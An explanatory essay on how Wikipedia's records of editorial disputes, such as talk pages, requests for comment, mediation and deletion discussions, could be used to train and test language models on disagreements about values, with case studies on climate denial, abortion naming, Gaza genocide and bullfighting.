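# Using records of editorial disagreement to train and evaluate how AI models handle disputes about values

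## How Wikipedia editors argue, decide and leave a record

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia written by volunteer editors since 2001. Almost anyone can change almost any article, so editors often disagree about what an article should contain, and they settle most of these disagreements in public. Every article has a talk page where editors debate its content. The software keeps past versions of articles and talk pages and records which editor made each change and when. The archive includes arguments about climate politics, religions, national borders and historical composers' love lives.

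Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy (NPOV) requires articles to describe disputes fairly and in proportion, without taking sides. Its consensus policy requires editors to decide by weighing arguments against policy, not simply by counting votes.

The archive interests people who build language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Users often ask these models about contested subjects. Developers might use a record of strangers with opposed views working out a shared text to train a model to take part in such disputes or mediate them, or to test how well it does either. The record's usefulness for training or testing depends on what editors leave in it at each stage of a dispute.

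### One dispute, stage by stage

On 14 October 2010, the editor Terra Novus wrote on the talk page of the article "Climate change denial" that its title was not neutral, and four minutes later renamed the article "Criticism of Climate Change". *I Beg to Differ* (De Kock and Vlachos, 2021) reprints parts of the quarrel that followed.

The first record of a dispute is the edit itself, which consists of a new version of the page and an edit summary, a short note in which the editor explains the change. The editor Terra Novus used an edit summary to argue that only one side of the climate debate uses the word "denial". Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit is presumed to have consensus until someone disputes or reverts it. An edit's survival can therefore serve as a label that editors accepted it, but a weak one, since an edit can survive because nobody read it.

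A week later another editor, DGaw, changed the opening sentence to describe people "said to be" downplaying global warming. A third editor, Dmcq, reverted the change, restoring the earlier text. Reverts are trace data, records that editors produce through ordinary activity and that researchers can extract automatically. A revert shows that somebody objected and to which words, but it includes the reason only if the editor wrote one down.

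DGaw then took the matter to the talk page, where editors are supposed to go when a compromise edit fails. Editors leave a thread of signed, dated comments there, usually with no label stating the outcome. Nobody has to declare a winner, and many threads just stop. Under the consensus policy, editors cannot always treat the silence of someone who has already taken part as agreement.

The climate article also carried a dispute tag, a banner warning readers that editors contested its neutrality. The page history records who added the tag and when, so researchers can use it to find disputes. De Kock and Vlachos found 7,425 disputed conversations this way. When they read 100 of them, 88 were real disagreements. The tag is an imperfect guide because some editors add it before any discussion has begun and some misuse it. According to Wikipedia's NPOV dispute page, an editor whose only contribution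 is to keep adding or removing the tag is probably abusing it.

If DGaw and Dmcq had stayed stuck, they could have asked for a third opinion, which is non-binding advice from a neutral editor, as long as no one else had joined the dispute. They could also have opened a request for comment (RfC), a formal call for outside editors to weigh in. The filer puts a neutrally worded question on the talk page, and a bot alerts a pool of volunteers. After 30 days a bot removes the notice, whether or not anyone has settled the question. MIT CSAIL's *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* lists three ways an RfC can end. An uninvolved editor, called the closer, may write a statement of the result, the participants may agree so overwhelmingly that they need no statement, or the discussion may go stale. About a third went stale in a collection of some 7,000 RfCs. A closing statement is probably the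 most informative label in the archive, because it gives a written verdict on the whole argument.

Experienced volunteers mediate disputes at the dispute resolution noticeboard. They help the disputants reach an agreement but do not argue for a side or impose a decision. Moving a dispute from the talk page to the noticeboard is called escalation. The filer completes a form giving the location of the dispute, the editors involved and an overview, and a volunteer eventually closes the case with a note. These notes vary a lot, and a closed case has not necessarily been resolved there. In October 2015 a volunteer closed a case about the word "author" in the article on Edgar Allan Poe, noting that the participants had agreed on a compromise (*Dispute resolution noticeboard/Archive 125*). Five years later the same volunteer closed an ill-tempered case about Chopin's love life because an RfC was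 already under way (*Dispute resolution noticeboard/Archive 200*). De Kock and Vlachos found that most archived cases carry the label "general closure", which volunteers often apply when the parties had not discussed the matter enough beforehand.

Arbitration is the last resort. The Arbitration Committee can issue binding decisions and ban people from editing, but editors can bring it only disputes that are not about an article's content, according to Wikipedia's dispute resolution page. Its rulings could be used as labels for conduct, to help a model recognise a disruptive editor, but they don't cover whether "denial" was the right word.

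Editors debate proposals to remove an entire article in a separate process called a deletion discussion, which has a time limit and ends in a recorded decision such as "keep" or "delete".

These procedures have also changed, which matters to anyone pooling the whole archive. Steven Zhang's *Dispute resolution* (2012) recounts that Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales personally arbitrated all major disputes until late 2003, when he handed the job to two committees. The noticeboard came much later. Until 2014, one kind of "request for comment" dealt with complaints about users, so the term covers different things in old and new records.

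### Consensus and the closer

Wikipedia editors judge consensus by the quality of the arguments "as viewed through the lens of Wikipedia policy", and it requires neither unanimity nor a majority. "I just don't like it" usually counts for nothing. If nine editors want a sentence removed because it annoys them, and four want it kept and can show that good sources support it, the editor who closes the discussion can decide in favor of the four. A program that predicted results by counting the editors on each side would get that case wrong.

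Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, an essay by editors, says that the number of editors on each side plays a role but cannot determine the outcome on its own. The closer should know every policy and guideline that participants cite and recognise those they invoke without citing, because editors often make a policy argument with a single word such as "undue". Discussions of controversial subjects also tend to have a long history. A model given only the thread would lack much of the knowledge that a competent closer uses.

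When the closer finds no consensus, the result depends on the type of dispute. A proposed change to an article normally fails and the earlier wording stays, but editors often remove contentious material about a living person. An article proposed for deletion normally survives, and a disputed title reverts to the last stable one. "No consensus" is therefore a tricky outcome label (a tag from the record that researchers use as the answer a model should predict), because it can go with either keeping or removing text.

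Wikipedia's other co-founder, Larry Sanger, argues in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus* that consensus originally meant agreement on how to represent competing positions fairly, but has become a procedure for deciding which position wins. His criticism fits an RfC that poses a yes-or-no question better than it fits the policy as a whole. Editors are still supposed to adapt proposals to bring in dissenters, and the Poe case ended in such a compromise. But anyone training a model on closing statements should expect many of them to be verdicts for one side.

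### What NPOV requires

Editors cannot vote NPOV away, or override it by consensus. On the English Wikipedia it comes down to a handful of rules about wording:

- Editors attribute opinions to whoever holds them. An article should not state that genocide is evil, but it can report that a named person called it the epitome of human evil.
- They do not present seriously contested claims as facts.
- They do not present uncontested facts as opinions. The sky is blue, and no source needs to "believe" it.
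- They prefer language that neither praises nor disparages the subject.
- They show how much support each view has relative to the others.

The last rule leads to due weight, the part of NPOV that gives each view space in proportion to its standing in reliable sources, not among editors or the general public. Wales offered a rough test in 2003. Commonly accepted reference works should support a majority view, and an editor should easily be able to name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. A view held by a tiny minority stays out, except perhaps in an article about the view itself. Giving a fringe claim the same weight as a mainstream view violates NPOV, even if it looks even-handed.

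The climate dispute shows how these rules can conflict. One editor, Hans Adler, appealed to due weight in answering the complaint about the title, saying that neutrality does not mean "balancing" in the manner of lazy journalists and that Wikipedia does not make fringe claims look more credible than they are. DGaw's complaint was about attribution. The opening sentence made a claim about the motives of "denialists" in the encyclopedia's own voice instead of attributing it to the people who use the term. Both arguments have a basis in the policy. Terra Novus's new title was also a problem, because editors are advised to avoid titles of the form "Criticisms of X", which confine an article to one side.

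Establishing the facts does not necessarily end a neutrality dispute. Wikipedia's NPOV dispute page traces most such disputes to the mistaken belief that a true statement is automatically neutral. The rules also differ between languages. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) describes NPOV as one of Wikipedia's five founding pillars but counts dozens of distinct policies across more than two hundred language editions.

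### From page histories to conversations

A talk page looks like a forum but is an ordinary wiki page. To reply, an editor adds text to the page, conventionally indenting the comment with colons and signing it. Each save stores a new version of the entire page. The file doesn't explicitly record which comment answers which, so researchers have to infer it.

*WikiConv* (Hua, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2018) did so for the full history of the English talk pages and four other language editions. Its program compares each version of a page with the one before, word by word, and classifies every difference as starting a thread or as adding, modifying, deleting or restoring a comment. It tracks where each existing comment begins and ends to tell additions from modifications. It detects restorations by keeping a list of the page's 100 most recently deleted comments, ignoring very short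 ones so that a second "Thanks!" is not mistaken for a restoration of the first. The program then links each action to the comment it answers and, where relevant, to the earlier action it changed.

The English part contains about 91 million conversations made up of 212 million actions. When Hua and colleagues checked samples by hand, the program had identified the type of action correctly 98 per cent of the time, and the reply link equally often. It still makes mistakes with discussions that editors move from one page to another.

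The effort is worthwhile because finished pages give a misleading record of the discussion. Modifications, deletions and restorations make up 40 per cent of the actions in the English data, and the final page doesn't show that any of them happened. The missing material is also a biased sample. Using an automatic toxicity scorer, Hua and colleagues found that other editors remove nearly a third of toxic comments within a day, and over 82 per cent of severely toxic ones. A model trained only on final pages would learn from arguments that look calmer than the ones people had.

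Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) built a more recent dataset, *Wiki-Talkie*, by splitting talk pages in five languages into threads using headings, signatures and indentation. They then used a language model to correct wrongly divided or wrongly attributed comments. They ordered each thread chronologically, which discards the branching of replies, but they also attached the article as it stood just before the first comment, so a model can see the text that people are arguing about.

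Edit summaries belong in the record too. When Dmcq reverted DGaw, Dmcq objected in the edit summary to "two lots of infuding". DGaw then asked on the talk page what "infuding" was, and Dmcq admitted to having no idea what the intended word was. Without the summary, the exchange makes no sense. De Kock and Vlachos measured the effect of including summaries by training a model to predict which disputes would escalate. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure from 0 to 1 that suits rare outcomes. Random guessing scored 0.121, and adding edit summaries raised the model's score from 0.373 to 0.400. The score fell to 0.33 when they left out the marker showing which lines were summaries, so summaries are evidently a different kind of utterance from comments. Wikipedia's procedures also distinguish the two, since an argument conducted entirely through edit summaries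 does not count as the prior discussion that editors need before seeking mediation.

### Other archives of structured argument

Several other sites keep comparable records. On Change My View, a forum on Reddit, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the replies that change their minds. Kialo and debate.org organise arguments for and against a claim. De Kock and Vlachos grant that debate platforms provide convenient labels for stances and winners, but object that people do not naturally converse that way. Discussions on Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia, are more like Wikipedia's own. Koutsiana, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction*, describe editors there voting "support" or "oppose", sometimes without giving a reason, until an uninvolved editor closes the discussion, usually without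 consensus in controversial cases. The question-and-answer network Stack Exchange has "meta" sites where users debate each community's rules and vote proposals up or down. Those votes measure a proposal's popularity, whereas a Wikipedia closer has to judge the quality of the arguments for it.

### How models learn from a record, and how researchers test them

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve those probabilities, using a signal that indicates which outputs are better. A talk-page archive could supply such a signal in three ways.

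In imitation learning, developers show the model a thread up to some point and train it to assign a higher probability to the comment an editor wrote next. The model learns to write like the editors in the archive, so it also picks up the habits of tiresome editors.

In preference data, a person or a rule marks one of two outputs as better. Developers often use such pairs to fit a scoring function r, where the probability that output A is preferred to output B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and a bigger gap in scores gives a more confident prediction. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score well.

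In training with reward, the model writes its own answer, a program or a judge grades it, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. For example, a developer could give the model one point if it predicts the same RfC result that the closer reached, and zero otherwise.

Testing requires held-out cases, which the model did not learn from. De Kock and Vlachos trained on 1,536 disputes, used another 329 to choose settings, and kept 330 for the final test. Only 46 of those 330 had escalated, so a few lucky guesses could move the score noticeably. Fucci and colleagues set a more open-ended task, in which a model reads the start of a real thread and writes the next comment in the role of the editor who wrote the original.

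Wikipedia disputes are hard to hold out as test cases because developers train large models on much of the public web. A model asked to predict the result of a 2015 RfC may well have been trained on the discussion and its closing statement. The safest test cases are disputes that began after the model's training data ends.

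## When an editorial dispute is a dispute about values

Wikipedia editors quarrel about birth dates and spelling as well as about abortion and war, so a developer who wants disputes about values has to pick them out. A normative dispute is a disagreement about what people ought to do or value, as opposed to what is the case. Whether the bull dies at the end of a Spanish bullfight is a question of fact, and whether anyone should hold bullfights is a normative one. On a talk page the two get tangled, because editors mostly argue about the wording of a sentence, and a single sentence can raise four questions at once:

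- The factual question is what is true. How much does the bull suffer?
- The sourcing question is what reliable sources say. Do reference works call bullfighting a blood sport?
- The rules question is what the site requires. If only critics use the word "torture", does the article have to attribute it to them?
- The values question is what people ought to value or do. Does a tradition justify an animal's pain?

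The rules question is also about what the article ought to say. But someone can answer it without endorsing the rules, just as a lawyer can explain a law they think is bad. A rough test for a normative dispute is whether the editors would still have something to argue about if they agreed on the facts, the sources and the rules.

### The climate thread, comment by comment

The 2010 dispute over the title "Climate change denial" seems to be only partly about values. "Denial" is an accusation as well as a description, but not all of the contributions that De Kock and Vlachos reprint are arguments about values.

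| Contribution | Claim | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Novus, first comment | The title isn't neutral | Rules |
| Terra Novus, edit summary | Only one side uses the word "denial" | Sourcing, with a value left unstated |
| Hans Adler, reply | Neutrality isn't balance, and fringe claims get no extra credibility | Rules, assuming an answer to the factual question |
| DGaw, first comment | The article is critical of "denialists" | Rules |
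| DGaw, edit | These people are only "said to be" downplaying warming | Rules |
| Dmcq, revert | One hedge is enough | Rules |
| DGaw, reply | The opening sentence asserts people's motives | Rules, with a factual question behind it |
| Dmcq, reply | "Has been associated with" already attributes the claim | Rules |

Terra Novus made a checkable claim about who uses the word "denial" but gave no source. Nobody here argues about whether the planet is warming or what anyone should do about it.

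The editors mostly left their values unstated. Terra Novus's edit summary is a reason to change the title only if people shouldn't have to bear a name their opponents chose for them, an idea Terra Novus never defended. The article's opening sentence said that people downplay warming "for financial or other sectional interests", which is a charge of bad faith. DGaw and Dmcq argued only about whether the article attributed that charge properly. Agreeing on what attribution requires would have ended their argument, but Terra Novus might still have thought the title unfair.

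Hans Adler came closest to making an open moral argument. To explain a rule, he gave the example of a lazy journalist who reports that most people find torture repugnant, then "balances" this with a professor who says that properly conducted torture poses no serious threat to the victim's health. The example persuades only readers who already find torture repugnant.

A researcher who labelled this thread "normative" would be basing the label on its topic. From the comments themselves, a model could mostly learn how editors argue about attribution.

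### What to call the two sides on abortion

Editors fought for years over the titles of two articles about the political movements for and against abortion. *Abortion now under arbitration* (Jorgenev, 2011) reported that the Arbitration Committee took up the dispute in August 2011, after formal mediation had failed, with nineteen editors as parties. The editor MastCell wrote that there was "clearly no One True Naming Convention" and blamed the trouble on the intransigence of the editors involved, which suggests that part of the conflict in a dispute like this comes from how editors behave.

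The committee doesn't rule on content, so it asked the community to hold a binding RfC. In *Requests for comment/Abortion article titles* (2012), editors collected evidence about usage for a month before anyone voted. Google Scholar returned 3,470 results for "pro-life movement" and 1,900 for "anti-abortion movement", while Google's news archive returned 13,400 for the first and 68,200 for the second. The stylebooks of the Associated Press, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* all discouraged "pro-life". The evidence therefore favored different terms depending on whether editors followed scholars or journalists.

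The arguments on the page go well beyond counting:

- Some editors favored "pro-choice" and "pro-life" because each movement would get the name it prefers. Others replied that activists designed both names to make their own side look good and the other side look bad.
- "Anti-abortion" next to "abortion-rights" gives one side a negative and the other a right.
- The title then in use, "Support for the legalization of abortion", suggests that abortion is normally illegal.
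- A title that Wikipedia makes up for itself leaves Wikipedia responsible for the framing, so it is safer to follow the sources.

A second RfC, *Requests for comment/Abortion advocacy movement coverage*, closed that November. The closer found that the sources supported both pairs of names and asked, "how can I determine a preference without it being my preference?" The closer deferred to scholarly sources, which seemed to favor "United States pro-choice movement" and "United States pro-life movement". Within about eight hours, another editor proposed "Pro-abortion movements" as the most neutral title available for the matching international article. The first reply, on Wikipedia's *Talk:Abortion-rights movements*, begins "Strongest conceivable oppose".

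In June 2018 editors reversed the choice and adopted "anti-abortion" and "abortion-rights". According to Wikipedia's current FAQ on the title, the site "does not use euphemisms" and "pro-life" is a branding device. In 2023 the editor Reesorville objected that "abortion rights" treats it as a fact that abortion is a human right. Reesorville also made a more ordinary complaint that "anti-abortion" is too broad, since it covers China's policy of restricting abortion to raise its birth rate, which is hardly part of the pro-life movement.

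Better facts could settle only the complaint about scope. After six years of evidence, editors still disagreed about whether a movement is entitled to the name it chose or readers are entitled to a neutral one. That meets the test for a normative dispute, even though nobody had to say whether abortion is wrong.

### When an article may say "genocide"

The word "genocide" describes and condemns at the same time, as does "cruel". Philosophers call such words "thick". An argument over whether to use "genocide" may therefore be about values, even though presumably everyone in it thinks genocide is evil.

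In 2024 Wikipedia editors debated whether to title an article "Gaza genocide", and supporters of the title won. According to Ynetnews' *Amid Gaza war, Wikipedia editors conclude Israel guilty of genocide*, supporters cited a Brookings Institution survey of Middle East researchers, in which a third considered Israel's actions genocide and another 41 per cent considered them serious war crimes akin to genocide. They also argued that a title need not be an assertion, since Wikipedia has an article called "Extraterrestrial life". Opponents said that the title violated the policy on neutral titles.

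A sentence in Wikipedia's own voice needs more justification. In an RfC that closed that September, opponents argued that the allegation was too widely disputed to state that way, especially before the International Court of Justice had ruled. The closer found consensus for including it, based on the strength of the arguments, and wrote that "it's not close". According to Jewish Journal, the closer discarded the argument that scholars had not yet reached a conclusion.

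Jimmy Wales took the opposite view in November 2025. By then, the "Gaza genocide" page had been locked because of disputes about its neutrality, according to Gizmodo. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) reports that Wales wrote that the article was not neutral because the claim is "highly contested". LexisNexis quotes the opening Wales would have preferred, which says that governments, NGOs and legal bodies have either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected the description. Wales also reminded editors that consensus cannot override neutrality, according to Ynetnews' *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias*. But on Wikipedia, the editors normally decide what neutrality requires in a given article.

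Wales and the closer both applied the rule that an article should not present a seriously contested claim as fact. They seem to have differed over whose disagreement counts. Wales's sentence names governments and legal bodies, while the closer had to assess a claim about scholars. Much of this dispute is therefore about sourcing and rules, but which mistake is worse is a question of values. Attributing the claim may present a genocide as a matter of opinion, while stating it as fact may call a state guilty of a crime before a court has ruled. People who fully agree that genocide is evil can rank those errors differently.

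### Describing a moral conflict, or taking part in one

All these cases allow two readings. On one, editors decide only how to describe a moral conflict, without resolving it. No closer has ever ruled on whether abortion is permissible. An editor who thinks abortion is murder can still honestly conclude from newspaper usage that the article should say "abortion-rights movement". NPOV exists so that such editors can write an article together with their opponents.

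On the other reading, choosing the description is itself a moral choice. For example, in *Digging Wikipedia*, Pentzold, Weltevrede and colleagues compared how editors of five language editions fought over bullfighting. In the Spanish article, editors repeatedly replaced the verb *lidiar*, "to fight" a bull, with verbs meaning to kill, murder, wound or torture. Editors tried to end the quarrel by citing the Spanish academy's dictionary, which defines bullfighting as "the art of fighting the bull". But that definition contains another loaded word, "art", which was among the most heavily contested terms in the French article, where editors kept changing it to "practice", "way" or "technique".

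The right reading depends on whether the rules and sources allow only one description. When they do, an editor can apply them without relying on a moral view of the subject. When they allow two, as the closer found in 2012, the editor needs some other way to choose. Deferring to scholars is a respectable way, and the closer plainly wasn't using it to impose an opinion about abortion. But scholars and newspapers favored different names, so deciding which of them to follow also determined the name.

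Most individual comments, including nearly all of those in the climate thread, fit the descriptive reading. The moral reading fits the decisions that sources can't settle, which are mainly about fairness to the people an article describes and to its readers.

### The case for using the archive

A developer who trains or tests a model on these disputes is relying on an argument with four premises:

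1. The archive contains real normative disputes.
2. Their recorded outcomes track something worth learning.
3. What a model learns from them carries over beyond an encyclopedia.
4. The people recorded have the standing to set the standard.

If all four premises are true, developers have a good reason to use the archive to teach models how to handle disputes about values, and to grade models against it. More modest uses need fewer premises. For example, teaching a model only to recognise what people find objectionable in a loaded phrase doesn't require the premises about outcomes and standing. Those two depend on what labels such as "no consensus" measure, who the editors are, and whether they have agreed to this use of their arguments.

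The abortion case shows that the archive contains some disputes about values, but not how common they are. A training set needs thousands of examples, and nobody can read 91 million conversations to look for them, so researchers use programs to find places where editors disagreed.

### Finding contested passages automatically

Dispute tags are the simplest signal. For each tag, De Kock and Vlachos took the talk-page conversation closest in time that involved the editor who had added the tag. They kept conversations with five to fifty contributions, excluding longer ones because those were often flame wars. The tags separate disputes about accuracy from disputes about neutrality, which corresponds roughly to the factual and rules questions, but they don't mark disputes about values.

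The method also misses disputes outside article talk pages. For example, it would miss the 2012 abortion debates, which took place on their own RfC pages. The limit of fifty contributions probably excludes some of the most serious conflicts along with the flame wars.

Reverted edits lead to the exact words in dispute. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, used them to build a set of questions with two competing answers, in these steps:

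1. Start from Wikipedia's list of controversial articles.
2. Find reverts that restored the previous text exactly.
3. Keep the cases where the two versions differ by a single word.
4. Drop any case in which one of the editors was anonymous, to get rid of vandalism, and any in which a program rates the two words as nearly identical in meaning.
5. Have a language model write a question that the disputed word answers.
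6. Have two people check every question, with a third to settle disagreements.

This left 694 disputable questions. The number of times editors had reverted the change served as a measure of how disputed each one was.

Each step makes sense for a set of factual questions, but together they remove a lot of evaluative language. DGaw's edit to the climate article would not qualify because it changed several words at once, and Terra Novus's retitling would not qualify because it didn't change the article's text. The checkers discarded pairs that they couldn't turn into a sensible question, and their instructions give two adjectives as the example, so they would probably discard an argument over whether to call a politician "controversial" or "outspoken". They also discarded synonyms, such as "publications" and "writings". Discarding that pair is harmless, but "killing" and "slaughter" are near-synonyms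 too, and the difference between them may be the whole dispute. Excluding anonymous editors would leave out the person who reopened the abortion argument in 2023, who had no account.

Even after this filtering, the checkers often disagreed about what to keep. Their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Sorting comments into factual, sourcing, rules and values questions would probably be at least as hard.

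Marjanović and colleagues used the questions to study how language models handle conflicting information. They asked three models each question, then asked it again alongside a passage containing one of the disputed words. The models switched to the passage's answer in about 60 to 64 per cent of these cases, compared with 61 to 78 per cent for facts that never change. This suggests that models that look things up are slower to accept new information on contested points. But the instructions called for a one-word answer, so a model would have got no credit for replying "editors disagree about this", which may well be the best reply when the dispute is about values.

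A third approach avoids the one-word limit. Pentzold and colleagues built a tool called Contropedia, which scores the links in an article by how much editors have fought over the sentences containing them. Each time an edit deletes or replaces something in a sentence, the links in that sentence split one point equally. In the English article on feta cheese, "Greece" scored highest because editors kept trying to add Macedonia, Turkey and Bulgaria as places of origin.

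The researchers found the fight over *lidiar* this way, so the method can pick up evaluative wording. But the score leaves out edits that only add text, so an editor can insert a paragraph of criticism without raising it. It also leaves out the deletion of whole sections and everything on the talk page.

All three methods detect that editors disagreed, but someone has to read the passage to find out what they disagreed about. The first premise therefore holds for individual examples, but a count of tags or reverts can't be used as a count of disputes about values.

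### Does it carry over beyond an encyclopedia?

A model could learn conclusions from the archive, such as which title editors chose, or habits, such as attributing a loaded word to the people who use it.

The conclusions don't even carry over well between editions of Wikipedia. When Pentzold and colleagues compared the bullfighting articles in five editions in 2016, they found that editors had written each one from scratch, with very different results. Editors had filed the English article under animal welfare and blood sports and included a close-up photograph of a dying bull. The Spanish article treated bullfighting as national culture and gave criticism one paragraph, with a link to a separate article. French editors had removed the link to criticism. The Catalan article mentioned the charge of cruelty in its introduction, and its map showed Catalonia in red, for its ban, and the rest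 of Spain in green. The Portuguese article had carried a banner disputing its quality since 2009.

The comparison covers only one subject, which the researchers chose because it is so controversial, and it looks at articles, not models. Even so, a model that learned how the dispute was settled in English would be badly wrong about how it was settled in Spanish. It would presumably do no better with a family in Seville arguing about whether to take the children to a bullfight.

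Habits have a better chance, but encyclopedia editors can describe both sides and leave the moral question open, which most people can't do. A town council voting on whether to close its bullring has to choose, and so does someone deciding whether to have an abortion. The closer of the second abortion RfC deferred to the literature, asking "who are we to judge in the face of scholars?" Editors can settle what to call a movement by checking scholarly usage, but the council can't decide how to vote that way.

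The setting also differs in that Wikipedia editors have to end up with one text and share a set of rules for getting there. De Kock and Vlachos point out that participants in a formal debate are trying to win over an audience and have no reason to agree with each other. Lessons from Wikipedia seem most likely to apply where opponents also have to agree on one text, such as a joint statement, a school curriculum or a party platform. The second abortion RfC had a structure that would suit any of these. For each proposed title, editors were to list the arguments for it, those against it, and those "known to be irrelevant".

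The third premise looks false for conclusions and plausible for habits, at least where people are drafting something together. Researchers could test it by training one copy of a model on talk-page disputes and another on the same amount of ordinary article text, then giving both copies disputes from outside Wikipedia, such as the minutes of that council. The people involved would judge which copy better identified what they disagreed about and which one produced wording they could accept. If the first copy responded to a woman who wanted advice about her pregnancy by requesting reliable sources, that would show it had learned the wrong habit.

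## What the recorded outcome of a dispute measures

*How to disagree well* (de Kock, Stafford and Vlachos, 2022) reprints an argument between two editors of Wikipedia's article on fenugreek over whether to call the plant "a herb" or "an herb". One editor cited Wikipedia's rule that an article keeps the national variety of English it started with, and this one had started with "a herb". The other didn't care which it was, but objected to anyone changing it and told the first editor to stop wasting people's time. The first editor offered to wait a few weeks for other views, and changed the wording when none came.

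"A herb" may have won because the editor who wanted it had the better argument, and the rule does seem to support that wording. It may also have won because that editor was more persistent, or because the other editor got fed up and stopped arguing. Each explanation is at least partly true, and the edit history would look the same in every case.

Outcome labels from more serious disputes are ambiguous in the same way. A developer who rewards a model for predicting outcomes presumably wants it to learn which arguments are good. But if the larger or more stubborn side usually wins, the model will learn to identify that side, and if most disputes just stop, it will learn to notice when people are tired. The case for using the archive depends on recorded outcomes reflecting something worth learning, so it matters why most disputes end as they do.

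### Requests for comment, and the people who close them

Im (2018) released *rfc.sql*, a dataset of 7,316 RfCs from the English Wikipedia dating from 2011 to 2017. *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang, 2019) describes what Im, Zhang and their colleagues learned from it. The researchers could easily find formally closed RfCs because a formal closure leaves a visible box around the discussion. For the rest, they checked who had removed the RfC notice. If an editor had removed it, they assumed that people had ended the discussion on purpose. If the bot had removed it after 30 days without activity, they counted the RfC as stale.

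They could classify 7,087 RfCs this way:

- Closers formally closed 57.7 per cent.
- Editors informally ended 9.5 per cent.
- The remaining 32.9 per cent went stale.

The label "stale" covers several different situations. The researchers read 40 RfCs that had no closure. In 14 of them, participants complained about the editor who had opened the RfC, for example because the question was vague or biased. In four, the participants bickered so much that newcomers had trouble joining in. In another four, nearly everyone agreed, so nobody saw any need for a closing statement. The bot removed the notice from two of those four, so the dataset would list them as stale even though the participants had reached a consensus. The other 18 discussions contained no explanation, and the researchers suspected that outsiders weren't interested.

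Ten of the most frequent closers explained in interviews why they don't close some RfCs. One had skipped an RfC because it would affect one small part of an article that might get 15 views a day. Six mentioned lacking expertise in the subject, and six mentioned discussions too complicated to make sense of. One avoided anything with more than 300 comments "or where feelings are running very high" and left it to "one of Wikipedia's big names". Another had closed a fight between two factions, and people held that against the closer in a later application for a role on the site.

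The RfCs with a verdict are therefore a biased sample. Editors seem less likely to formally close angry disputes over values than most other disputes, although they do close some, such as the abortion RfCs.

Im, Zhang and their colleagues also trained models to predict which RfCs would go stale, using 61 features of each RfC, such as the number of comments, the experience of the participants and the tone of the language. The best model was right 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for always guessing that an RfC would not go stale. A model that used only the size and shape of the discussion was right 73.3 per cent of the time. One that used only the tone of the comments was right 67.3 per cent of the time, about the same as always guessing "not stale". RfCs with many comments and long chains of replies were more likely to go stale, and those with experienced participants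 were less likely to.

Whether an RfC gets a verdict seems to depend mostly on how much reading it requires and who takes part. Im notes that the model was nearly as accurate one week after an RfC opened, when much of the arguing was still to come. The interviews don't fully support this, since the closers said that bickering put them off. The researchers' measures of contentiousness may have been too crude to detect this effect, because they relied heavily on poll results and counts of replies.

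### Does the closer weigh arguments or count them?

Six of the ten closers told the researchers that an RfC is not a vote, and seven said they carefully considered policy. Two said that the majority still matters, and one of them said that an RfC "kind of is" a vote "in a sense". MIT CSAIL quotes Zhang as finding "much less of a voting mentality" in RfCs than in Wikipedia's other procedures.

The labels can't show whether closers weighed the arguments or counted the votes, because the two methods usually give the same answer. About half of the RfCs had a section for a poll, and most polls on a yes-or-no question strongly favored one side. If nine out of ten editors support a change and the closer approves it, either method could have led to that decision. Telling the methods apart requires cases in which the closer sided with the minority.

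Editors can also make a view look more popular than it is. Three closers described editors who created fake accounts or recruited friends to do this. One said they probably wouldn't close an RfC if they suspected it.

Another test of the label is how often a second closer would have reached the same verdict. Zhang reports on 80 RfCs whose closures editors had formally reviewed. Reviewers upheld 40 per cent of the closures, and 25 per cent were changed in some way, such as being withdrawn or overturned. These were only 1.1 per cent of the RfCs, and somebody had objected to every one, so the figures don't give an error rate for closers in general. The interviews contain a couple of anecdotes about closers who worked together. In one group, everyone read the RfC separately and reached the same conclusion apart from minor points. Another closer said that working with a partner had sometimes shown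 their own view to be wrong.

A proper test would have several experienced closers independently write verdicts on the same hundred RfCs. If two closers agreed only 80 per cent of the time, a model that matched the recorded verdict 80 per cent of the time would be doing about as well as a person could. Without knowing how often closers agree, nobody can say whether the model's score is good. The test would also show how much the record depends on a few individuals. Of the 759 people who closed an RfC in the dataset, 57 per cent did so only once, and one account closed 352.

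### Predicting deletions by counting votes

Deletion discussions are much more numerous than RfCs and easier for a program to read. An editor nominates an article, and other editors post a verdict in bold, such as "keep" or "delete", followed by their reasons. After at least seven days, an administrator closes the discussion. Mayfield and Black collected more than 423,000 discussions held from 2005 to 2018 for *Stance Classification, Outcome Prediction, and Impact Assessment* (2019).

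One of them was about an article called "Missed Call". The nominator described it as social commentary without references for its main claims, and another editor called it junk. A third, Ankur Jain, added links to the article and voted to keep it. A fourth said that missed calls were very common in their culture. After eight votes and thirteen comments, the administrator kept the article.

The label "keep" could mean that the nominator was wrong, or that the nominator was right and somebody then fixed the article. Editors rewrote "Justin Bieber on Twitter", for example, during a debate with nearly 100 votes. Training data from such a case would pair complaints about the original version with a verdict on the revised one.

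To test how well votes alone predict the result, Mayfield and Black gave a simple statistical model only the number and percentage of votes for each option. The model was right 93.5 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for always guessing "delete", so using the votes removed three quarters of the errors. Mayfield and Black conclude that administrators rarely depart from the view of the group, even though a deletion discussion is not supposed to be a popular vote.

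This is strong evidence that the label usually matches the larger side's position, but it doesn't show that arguments are irrelevant. If ten editors search for sources about a band, find none and vote to delete the article, the majority also has the better argument. If the model is wrong 6.5 per cent of the time, it should get around 27,000 discussions in the full collection wrong. Many of these will have had no clear majority, but in some an administrator must have overruled a clear majority for a good reason. A test made from those cases would reveal more about a model's judgement than a random sample would.

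Votes also predict the outcome less accurately in long discussions. When a discussion had more than ten contributions, the vote-counting model was correct about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for short discussions that ended in deletion.

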